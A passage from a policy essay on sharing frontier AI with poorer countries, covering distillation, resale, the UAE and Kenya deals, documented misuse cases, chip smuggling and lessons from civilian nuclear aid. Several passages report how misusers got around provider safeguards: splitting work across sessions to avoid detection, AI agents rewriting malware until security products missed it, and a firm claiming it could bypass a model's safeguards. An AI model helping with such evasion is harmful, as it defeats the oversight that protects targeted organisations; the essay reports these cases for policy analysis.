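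Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February figures, is more sceptical. It considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. It estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That much data could meaningfully improve a model, since a comparable dataset for an American open model had 20 billion tokens. But training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, and the best models now also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored. A developer has to generate most of those attempts with its own model, on its own chips.

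Another sceptical article, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), accepts that data from a frontier model gives a new reasoning model a fast start, but argues that distillation is not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing access to such data would not slow that progress much.

The February estimate predates the largest campaigns. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Interconnects assumed the earlier ones were, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. This weakens the argument that the quantities are too small to matter, but not the argument about reinforcement learning. Distillation probably saves a capable developer time and money in particular areas, such as programming, without replacing the rest of its work. The number of exchanges doesn't show whether distillation is the "core" of anyone's strategy.

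Providers can also reduce how much data distillers harvest. Anthropic's early results suggest that new safeguards cut this data by 90 to 99 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The safeguards also required some honest developers to change their software, and the filters occasionally block harmless requests. Interconnects doubts that a company can fully prevent distillation while selling API access.

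### Why poor states are different

The best-known distillers are well-funded Chinese companies. Most are not recipients in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and its only agreement with them was the terms attached to the accounts they used. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of whether Kenya or Bangladesh would honour a deal.

A poor state would find it difficult to copy a frontier model. Anyone can collect a model's answers, but using them to train a competitive model requires chips, engineers and a good model to start from. A university might distil a small model for a local language, which would breach most providers' terms but hardly threaten their business.

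Poor states can still benefit from distillation by others. If Alibaba improves a model with Claude's answers and then publishes the weights, a ministry in Nairobi can download them. The ministry gets some of the benefit of American research without paying for it, but has taken nothing from Anthropic and made the company no promise. Refusing to sell to the ministry would not stop this.

Each country that gains hosted access could become another source of ordinary-looking accounts for distillers, even if its government keeps every promise. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic's services are available. A provider can limit this fraud by checking who its customers are, and a recipient government could help by acting against local resellers.

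### Methods, people and resale

A recipient can also copy methods or hire people who know them. Much of this is lawful, and some of it is how science normally works, since a company that publishes a technique can't expect payment from everyone who reads about it.

The leading American companies probably gain more from hiring than they lose. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Poorer countries, which can offer even less, usually lose the people they train. An engineer who returns home from a leading laboratory may bring experience that the home country did not pay for, but that country may have paid for the engineer's education.

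American developers also learn from Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, which used material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in training its model Inkling. This was lawful because Moonshot had published the model openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their outputs. So whether learning from another developer's model counts as free-riding depends on what the model's owner agreed to.

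Resale causes a more direct loss. Suppose a provider charges $20 a month in rich countries and $4 in poor ones. A local reseller could buy accounts at $4 and sell them to rich customers at $10. The provider loses $16 a month on each customer who switches, and may respond by ending the low price for everyone. Resale of access already happens on a large scale. Anthropic found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Re-exported chips can also reach a rival, which is a security problem as well as a commercial one.

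Honest users in poor countries have an interest in stopping resale, because providers can keep offering cheap access only if it stays with the intended recipients. Their governments may still tolerate resale, since resellers employ people and the losses fall on a foreign company.

### Paying with money: the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows how much a rich recipient can offer in return. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a partnership that includes an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. According to the White House, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against diversion. These commitments added to a plan, announced that March,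 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

On paper this is the opposite of free-riding. The UAE buys the chips, pays for the buildings and adds capacity in the provider's own country. The requirement to match its data centres with capacity there is a particularly good form of reciprocity because the UAE's contribution grows with the benefit it receives.

The headline sum of $1.4 trillion may overstate what the United States gained. Spread evenly, it is $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. Emirati state funds have large reserves, but they also invested heavily in the United States before the deal. If they would have invested $100 billion in a given year anyway, only the other $40 billion would be due to the chips. The UAE will also own the assets and expect a return, so the investment is not a gift.

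A rich recipient can later become a provider itself. In November 2025, the UAE announced a $1 billion initiative to expand AI in Africa (Munga 2026, *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*). The UAE may therefore gain some of the goodwill that American technology creates in Africa.

### Paying with alignment: Kenya

Kenya can't pay on this scale, because the UAE's promised investment is more than ten times Kenya's annual economic output. Munga, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that Kenya instead sign a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, which already has such deals with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Munga wants the deal to be reciprocal and to reflect Kenya's development priorities.

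Kenya could offer mostly alignment. Munga describes American strategy as dependent on partners that share American technology values and infrastructure standards. Analysts see four African countries, Kenya, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, as "swing states" that could adopt either American or Chinese AI. China already dominates Africa's digital infrastructure, and its $50 billion pledge to the continent in 2024 included 20 digital infrastructure projects. In a deal of this kind, the United States would therefore ask Kenya to build more of its future systems to American standards and give American companies an early place in its market.

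If Chinese equipment of similar quality would save Kenya $15 million a year, choosing American equipment costs Kenya that amount. This is a real payment even if no money reaches Washington, but an American official who looked only at revenue might think Kenya was getting favourable terms and giving little back.

Political alignment is harder to verify than an investment, and Kenya has good reasons not to align exclusively with one partner. It is working with India and Italy to expand AI across Africa, and it signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a month after Munga's article appeared. If the United States expected Kenya to reject Chinese technology, it might regard the signing as free-riding. If it had asked only for open competition and common security standards, Kenya would not have broken any commitment. Whether a recipient is free-riding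 depends on what the two sides agreed, so a vague deal makes it easy for one side to accuse the other without giving them a way to settle the dispute.

### Do recipients already pay?

Critics of AI benefit sharing think the leading AI powers owe a debt to recipient countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" can amount to dependency, and that talk of "benefits" hides the extraction that produced them. On this view, poor countries have already supplied labour, data and minerals, and the AI they receive is partial compensation.

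The best evidence is about labour. Models learn partly from people who label text and images or judge answers. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a safety filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover other staff and costs. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52 an hour, so the pay was ordinary by local standards, but the work was much more distressing than a receptionist's.

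The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total. Workers' pay made up no more than 16 percent of the hourly rate, so doubling it would have cost OpenAI at most about $32,000, even if OpenAI had covered the whole increase. This is strong evidence that OpenAI could have afforded better pay, but the case concerns one supplier and a few dozen workers, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

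Nobody has a reliable count of data labellers. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people worldwide do online gig work, but this includes designers, programmers and translators, and many labellers work in offices like Sama's instead.

Even if the workers accepted the jobs because their alternatives were worse, as an economist might argue, the employer may still have exploited them. A deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair if one side uses the other's poverty to keep nearly all the gain. Raising pay would address this complaint directly, but giving the Kenyan government cheap access to a model would not, because the government didn't do the labelling.

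What developers owe for their training data is harder to price. Developers who haven't paid for their training text often argue that learning from a text leaves the original intact. A distiller could say the same about learning from Claude's answers. The cases differ because distillers used false accounts and agreed to terms they meant to break. But a developer that thinks it owes nothing to the people who wrote its training text can't object to distillation just because someone profited from its work without paying.

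Minerals are a different case because buyers pay for them. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and is a major source of tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. AI accounts for only part of the demand for these minerals, and much of the cobalt goes into batteries. The main complaint is that mining countries capture little of the final value and bear much of the harm to miners and the environment. Higher royalties, safer mines and local processing would address that better than access to AI.

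Whether a supplier can turn such contributions into better terms depends on how easily the buyer can replace them. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI with global health, where countries that provide genetic resources have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products. Indonesia gained some leverage in 2007, when it stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to the World Health Organization because it could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them. Four years later, the organisation's members adopted a framework that links access to such samples with a share of vaccines and other benefits. Indonesia's samples had no good substitute, whereas companies can replace Kenyan labellers by moving the work to another country or, increasingly, by having models grade answers.

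Wiaterek and Snoeij see more promise in India's position. India is a very large open market for technology companies and was already OpenAI's second-largest when they wrote. A provider that wants Indian customers has to offer India something, whether or not it thinks it owes anything for past labour or data. Smaller countries might get similar leverage by negotiating together, but a country with few paying customers and no scarce resource has little to rely on besides a moral claim.

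## How shared AI could be used against the provider or its allies

Hostile use, which the worst-case calculation treated as a single probability, could come about in four ways. The recipient's government could use the technology against the provider or an ally. A friendly government could change sides, or fall and leave the technology to its successor. Criminals or armed groups in the country could get hold of it. Somebody could pass it to a stronger rival. For each form of sharing, a provider needs to know which of these it makes easier, what else a hostile user would need, and whether anyone would notice in time.

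### A recipient government in a conflict

Hosted access is enough for a government to use AI for espionage, because its agencies already have operators, targets and a use for what they steal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude's coding tool against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Some of the intrusions succeeded.

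In September 2026 Anthropic reported a similar case involving a Russian-speaking operator, whose methods match those of a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. When a security product detected the operator's software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it.

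Using shared AI for weapons also requires expertise and hardware. In the weapons cases that Anthropic describes, the users already had both, and Claude mainly replaced programmers. One user, whom Anthropic links to research institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. An army would still need jammers, aircraft and up-to-date intelligence to act on the software's recommendations. An Iran-linked user compiled handbooks for tracking American warships from public sources, such as ship transponders and photo captions. These handbooks are dangerous only to ships within range of hostile missiles.

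The United Arab Emirates is a better guide to how a recipient would behave than China, Russia or Iran, since no American government chose to supply those three. Anthropic links UAE officials, with high confidence, to an influence operation that one person ran with Claude. The operator managed about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony for two supposedly independent witnesses to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files reached their audiences.

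This was propaganda and snooping, far less serious than an armed attack, and it required only an ordinary account rather than the chips that Washington agreed to sell. Even so, officials of the UAE, a valued partner in a technology deal, were apparently using American AI against legislators in allied countries.

Open weights let a military adapt a model in private. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at Chinese institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not stop it, and outsiders learned of the work because the researchers published a paper. The work required a modest amount of computing power and a collection of military text, which most armies could manage. China's military no longer depends on American models for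 this kind of work. In October 2025 Reuters described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek.

Small chips are even harder to keep from a hostile army. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used a module from Nvidia's Jetson Orin line to find targets. Nvidia makes these modules for robots and cameras, and the drone's was mounted on a Chinese-made minicomputer. The module is far weaker than a data-centre chip, but it is small enough for a drone to carry. The trade in ordinary parts is also very large. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, counted at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. Refusing a poor country a data centre would do almost nothing to keep such parts out of hostile weapons.

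A provider has the best chance of noticing misuse when it hosts the model. But hostile users split their work across many sessions so that no single session reveals their purpose, and some attacks are very quick. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports breaches that took two to three hours, so a daily review of suspicious accounts would have come too late. A government could also use a model only for tax and health services until a war began, so years of harmless use are weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

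### A friendly government that falls or changes sides

No government that received advanced chips under a deal like Qatar's has yet fallen, so the evidence comes from older technology. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution. It then stopped supplying spare parts, which grounded many of the aircraft, but Iran kept others flying for decades. The US Defense Department estimated that about $7 billion of equipment it had given to the Afghan government was still in the country when the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, nine days after capturing their first provincial capital.

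A provider could close an account in nine days but probably couldn't remove a data centre. If a friendly government with hosted access fell, its successor would get only what the old government had saved. If the old government had chips on its own soil, the successor could keep using AI by loading an open-weight model. It would still need electricity, cooling, replacement parts and engineers, some of whom might have fled. Like Iran's aircraft, the chips would become less useful over time. They would be most dangerous in the first few years, when the new government might also be most hostile.

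Software built with a hosted model can also keep working after the provider cuts off access. Anthropic found that a consultant in Bamako had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three Malian mobile networks and compiles a file on any phone number without requiring a court order. It runs on local computers with local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further work with Claude but did not affect the finished system.

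Mali was a close military partner of France until coups in 2020 and 2021. The officers who took power pushed out French troops and brought in Russian fighters. This platform is recent, so they did not inherit it, and Anthropic describes it as a tool of domestic surveillance. But if an earlier, friendly government had built it with Western help, the new rulers would have acquired the phone records of everyone who had worked with French forces. So even a civilian or police system can become a security problem for the provider when a government changes sides.

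A coup may give no warning, but a recipient that changes sides slowly gives some. It might delay inspections, replace the managers of a data centre or start exercises with a new military partner. Each of these also has innocent explanations, and a provider that reacts to all of them will offend governments that never intended to change sides.

### Armed groups and criminals

An armed group can benefit from frontier AI without being given a data centre. Anthropic identified a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance and control software for three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once and assigned one to write code, another to do research and another to review the code.

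The company did not name the group, but the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from the context that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the area. A member of the Houthis' political bureau told the Associated Press that relying on open sources for weapons would be "unreasonable and illogical" for them (El Deeb, 2026, *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*).

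As far as Anthropic knows, the cell did not get a working weapon from this. It test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had failed. It already had a rocket, a launch site and people who understood flight control, none of which came from Claude. The Houthis had also fired longer-range missiles at Israel before, with Iranian help. Claude probably saved the cell some programming time, which is worth preventing but is much less serious than giving a militia a missile it could not otherwise have.

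Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The company found the activity and banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

Cyberattacks need much less equipment, so AI makes a bigger difference to small groups. The Next Web describes two people in Hunan, apparently undergraduates, who used groups of AI agents against roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic describes criminals who stole one victim's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

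The risk of stolen access keys grows with sharing. If a provider gives hosted access to 200 ministries and clinics, some will store their keys carelessly, and criminals anywhere could steal and use those keys. The provider might notice that a clinic's account was being used to write attack software in the middle of the night. The clinic is less likely to notice, particularly if it doesn't pay per request and never sees a bill.

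Open weights remove even this chance of detection. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out that skilled attackers may choose open models for that reason. The cases that providers report are therefore likely to overrepresent careless users relative to skilled ones.

### Diversion to a stronger rival

An armed group that obtained 10,000 advanced chips would struggle to power them, but a leading rival already has the data centres, engineers and models, and may lack only the chips. A poor recipient with no hostile intention or ability of its own can therefore do the most damage if its chips are diverted to such a rival.

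The largest public case involves servers from the American company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of them in 2024 and 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. About $510 million worth allegedly shipped over three weeks in April and May 2025.

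The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced new charges, unsealed on 8 December 2026. Prosecutors accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, of using front companies to order servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, and for customers in China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's own companies develops parts for missiles and radar. These are still allegations. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and the other two defendants are at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

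The case is one of several. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions with similar features, including respectable-looking buyers, relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that these routes were still active and that Chinese universities were among the buyers.

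Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely because the trade is hidden. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though sellers may exaggerate or list the same chips twice. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

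Trade records also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A sixfold gap in one product is hard to explain by innocent differences in how countries record trade.

Smuggling accounts for only some of the foreign chips China obtains. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has legally bought foreign chips equivalent to over 460,000 H100s, somewhat fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. In January 2026 the United States began to allow case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that the rule could permit up to a million chips, more than the median estimate of all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. A diverted H200 does less harm if China can buy the same chip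 openly, so the concern about recipients diverting chips is now strongest for newer models, such as the B200s allegedly included in the diverted servers.

Diversion is hard to notice in time. Prosecutors brought the first Super Micro charges ten months after the three-week surge in shipments, and Epoch AI published its comparison of trade records in September 2026. When inspectors visited, the defendants allegedly showed them "dummy" servers while the real ones were in China.

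Electricity use is harder to fake than a server count. If a server costs $400,000 and draws 12 kilowatts, $2.5 billion of servers would draw about 75 megawatts when running, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Dummy servers may fool an inspector who counts boxes, but they wouldn't use that much electricity. Before shipping, a seller could also ask whether the buyer has a building with that much power.

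### How the known cases began

The cases described here give some idea of how hostile users get hold of AI. There are 13, counting the Russian drone parts as one case and the Super Micro prosecution as another. In one, Anthropic caught a team of Russian freelancers using Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had trained its targeting system on combat footage from Ukraine and tested code on real circuit boards.

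| How the user got the technology | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A government's deliberate transfer to a less-developed state | 0 | None |
| An account with an American AI company | 9 | Chinese and Russian espionage, the Yemeni cell, Mali's surveillance platform |
| Theft | 1 | The stolen API key |
| Public release of a model | 1 | ChatBIT |
| Commercial sale of hardware | 2 | Drone parts, Super Micro servers |

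In eight of the 13 cases, the user was in China or Russia or was supplying customers there. Less-developed states appear in three cases. The user lived in Mali in one and in Yemen in another, and in the third, the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly passed through Southeast Asia. The UAE case involves a recipient to which the United States deliberately transferred technology, but it concerns different technology.

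The zero in the table is some evidence against the fear that aid to poor countries is the main way AI reaches the provider's enemies. Those enemies can already open accounts under false names, download models and buy chips through intermediaries. But the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments have made few deliberate transfers of frontier AI, most of them recent. If there had been 20 transfers, each with a 5 percent chance of ending in hostile use, the chance of seeing no hostile use would still be 36 percent. Eleven of the cases also come from Anthropic or American prosecutors, who find the kinds of misuse they are equipped to look for. Neither would have a record of a government that quietly misused chips at home.

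The Super Micro case is also closer to deliberate sharing than the term "commercial sale" suggests. Washington allowed advanced chips to go to Southeast Asia while banning their export to China, so it was relying on Southeast Asian buyers not to pass them on. A government that negotiates a transfer can vet the buyer more carefully than a company seeking a sale, but it would also ship more of the chips that smugglers want.

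### Whether defenders or attackers gain first

Withholding AI from a country also withholds it from the people who protect that country's computers, and poorer states are already among the victims of cyberattacks. The Russian-speaking operator took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. The pair in Hunan retrieved citizens' records from an agency in Southeast Asia. Neither attack depended on anyone sharing AI with the victim's country, and refusing to share it would have left the country's defenders with less AI to use.

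Supporters of wide access can add that most software is shared across countries. A hospital in Nairobi runs many of the same programs as one in Ohio, so when a defender in Kenya finds a flaw, the fix can protect American patients too. Attackers can also reach the provider's own systems through an ally with weak security, because partners exchange emails, files and passwords.

The opposing argument is that an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to write a patch, test it and install it everywhere. Suppose attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, and attackers can exploit a new flaw after one day. A bank that installs the patch within a week is exposed for six days. A ministry with two technicians might take 90 days and be exposed for 89. Equal access would help the bank far more than the ministry, even though the provider might have shared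 the model mainly to help the ministry. Tools that rewrite themselves after detection, like the Russian-speaking operator's, could make the delay more harmful.

If the defenders got the model 90 days earlier, the ministry could repair the flaw before anyone exploited it. Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model only to selected companies so they could secure critical software, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. The Nairobi hospital benefits when one of those companies repairs a program the hospital uses, but it gets no help with software that only Kenyans use or with settings that its own staff got wrong.

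Giving defenders a head start also requires the provider to tell them from attackers. The US government did not try to separate them when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026. It issued the order after another company said it could get around the safeguards on Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, calling this "cartoonish". He objected that the government was willing to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain. The order kept the models from foreign attackers, but it also took them from hospitals, banks and security agencies in allied countries.

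Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one distillation campaign, and it credits strong safeguards. This is encouraging for hosted access, but the safeguards may deserve less credit than Anthropic gives them, because the company offered Mythos to few customers and the June order interrupted access.

The argument that sharing helps defenders is much weaker outside cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to everyone, but no equivalent fix protects against a better-guided missile. Biology is in between, because AI can help design vaccines as well as pathogens, but a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. A provider also finds it harder to judge who is a defender in biology. The biological cases that Anthropic reported involved working scientists, and the company did not claim they meant harm.

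Even help with safety can strengthen a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make the model more capable. Tests for dangerous knowledge of weapons can reveal sensitive information to anyone who helps run them, and a partner could hide a backdoor in any system the two sides build together. The paper identifies shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements as safer subjects for cooperation. A provider that wants to strengthen a recipient's defences without taking on these risks could begin with software fixes, warnings about attacks and a hosted service that checks the recipient's software.

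## What civilian nuclear aid did to the spread of weapons

Nuclear aid is the best-documented case of rich states sharing technology that has both civilian and military uses. Reactors and bombs depend on much of the same science, equipment and training. The leading nuclear states still helped dozens of others build reactors, usually in return for a promise not to build bombs. Scholars disagree about whether this help spread weapons, partly because they measure different kinds of help.

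### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

After the Second World War the United States tried to keep its nuclear knowledge to itself, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did so in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different approach, Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would help other countries with reactors, fuel and training, and an international body would check that they used the help peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began this work in 1957. American officials also wanted influence. In a 1957 report, the National Security Council expected that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would make other states more willing to accept safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping meant to reveal any diversion to weapons.

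The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) turned this approach into a general bargain. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to build or acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that had this technology promised to help them. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader similarly shares discoveries in return for a laggard's restraint.

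The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that matter most for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, to a few percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for a weapon. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. A member can build plants for both under inspection, then leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea, which had received a research reactor and training from the Soviet Union, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

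The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to its other members, and civilian nuclear help is much of what the others get in return. Recipients complained when suppliers later refused to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants, technology that many members believed the treaty had promised them.

Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than some people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more could have them within a decade, but Knox and Squassoni (2021) count only nine nuclear states in total. Stafford and Trager give civilian nuclear aid some of the credit, especially in Egypt and Ukraine. But the gap between forecast and outcome is much smaller if measured against the US Defense Department's 1963 prediction of 12 nuclear states in total. The department expected cost, lack of military need and legal restrictions to hold some states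 back.

### India's test and the suppliers' response

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion with civilian help from several countries, none of which supplied everything it needed. Canada provided a research reactor. The United States provided heavy water, which slows neutrons so that the reactor can run on unenriched uranium. Running the reactor turns some of that uranium into plutonium. Between 1958 and 1964 India built a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, using chemical equipment bought in the United States and Europe and training from the United States. The equipment was easy to buy because most people then assumed that reprocessing was for civilian purposes, according to Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*.

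India exploded its device in May 1974. It had promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty.

It is harder to tell whether the help gave India the idea of building a bomb. Fuhrmann cites the analyst Roberta Wohlstetter, who pointed out that Canadian and American help came before India showed a strong interest in nuclear explosives. But China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. India might have wanted a bomb after that even without a foreign reactor, although building the bomb would have taken longer.

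Suppliers tightened their rules after India's nuclear test. Canada had ended its nuclear cooperation with India by 1976, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for sales. The United States also opposed planned exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reports that in each case the United States stopped at least some of the exports or won stronger safeguards. From 1978 the United States would supply a country only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including any that the country had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt this rule until 1992.

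The suppliers did not always hold firm. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell India nuclear fuel and reactor parts, although India had nuclear weapons and had still not joined the treaty. Fuhrmann attributes the deal mainly to Washington's wish for a partner against China. States that had given up weapons to get civilian help could now see India receiving the same help after refusing to give them up.

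### Does ordinary civilian help raise the risk?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argues that civilian nuclear aid contributes to the spread of weapons in two ways. It makes a weapons programme more feasible by supplying equipment and skills. It also makes one more tempting, because scientists who have mastered much of the technology, and the agencies that employ them, may want to go further. South African policy-makers, whose nuclear engineers had trained in the United States, attributed their weapons programme to a "technological can-do mentality".

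Fuhrmann's dissertation uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. For each country and year, Fuhrmann counts the agreements the country had signed that entitled it to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. A hazard model then estimates how the number of agreements changes the chance that a state without a weapons programme will start one that year, controlling for income, industry, military disputes, alliances, type of government and trade. Fuhrmann finds that states with more agreements are more likely to start a programme and more likely to succeed, particularly if they also face a security threat. Even training scientists or providing a research reactor raises the risk.

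A count of agreements is a crude measure of help, because an agreement to train a few scientists counts as much as one to supply a reactor. Many of the countries with the most agreements never seriously tried to build a bomb. Japan had 122 by 2000 and Belgium had 93, while India had 39. Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea are not among the top 30. The number of agreements is therefore a poor way to identify dangerous recipients, though these totals don't refute the statistical result, which accounts for timing and the other factors.

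The article was controversial, and Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to it in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2010). The main alternative to Fuhrmann's account is that a few transfers closely related to bomb-making cause most of the spread of weapons.

### Help with the bomb itself

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tests the effect of "sensitive" nuclear assistance. Sensitive assistance means help with designing or building a weapon, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. It excludes research and power reactors, scientific exchanges and uranium mining. By this definition, 12 countries received sensitive assistance between 1958 and 1997.

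Kroenig also uses a hazard model, covering 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Sensitive assistance raises a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 percent, to about eight times what it would otherwise be. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, the increase is 338 percent. These are relative increases in a small risk. If a state had a 0.15 percent chance of getting the bomb each year, sensitive assistance would raise that to about 1.2 percent, and the chance over ten years from 1.5 percent to 11.5 percent.

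Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it held when Kroenig removed these three countries one after another, and because the countries' histories support it. In 1958 Israel had only an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

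Kroenig's result leaves open whether ordinary civilian help is safe. Fuhrmann controls for sensitive assistance, to check that a few such transfers aren't producing his result, and still finds support for the broader claim. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow also found a risk in officially peaceful help. In their 2014 study, which Miller cites, states that received IAEA technical aid related to the fuel cycle, which includes making and processing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the treaty, since the IAEA both provides civilian help and checks that nobody misuses it.

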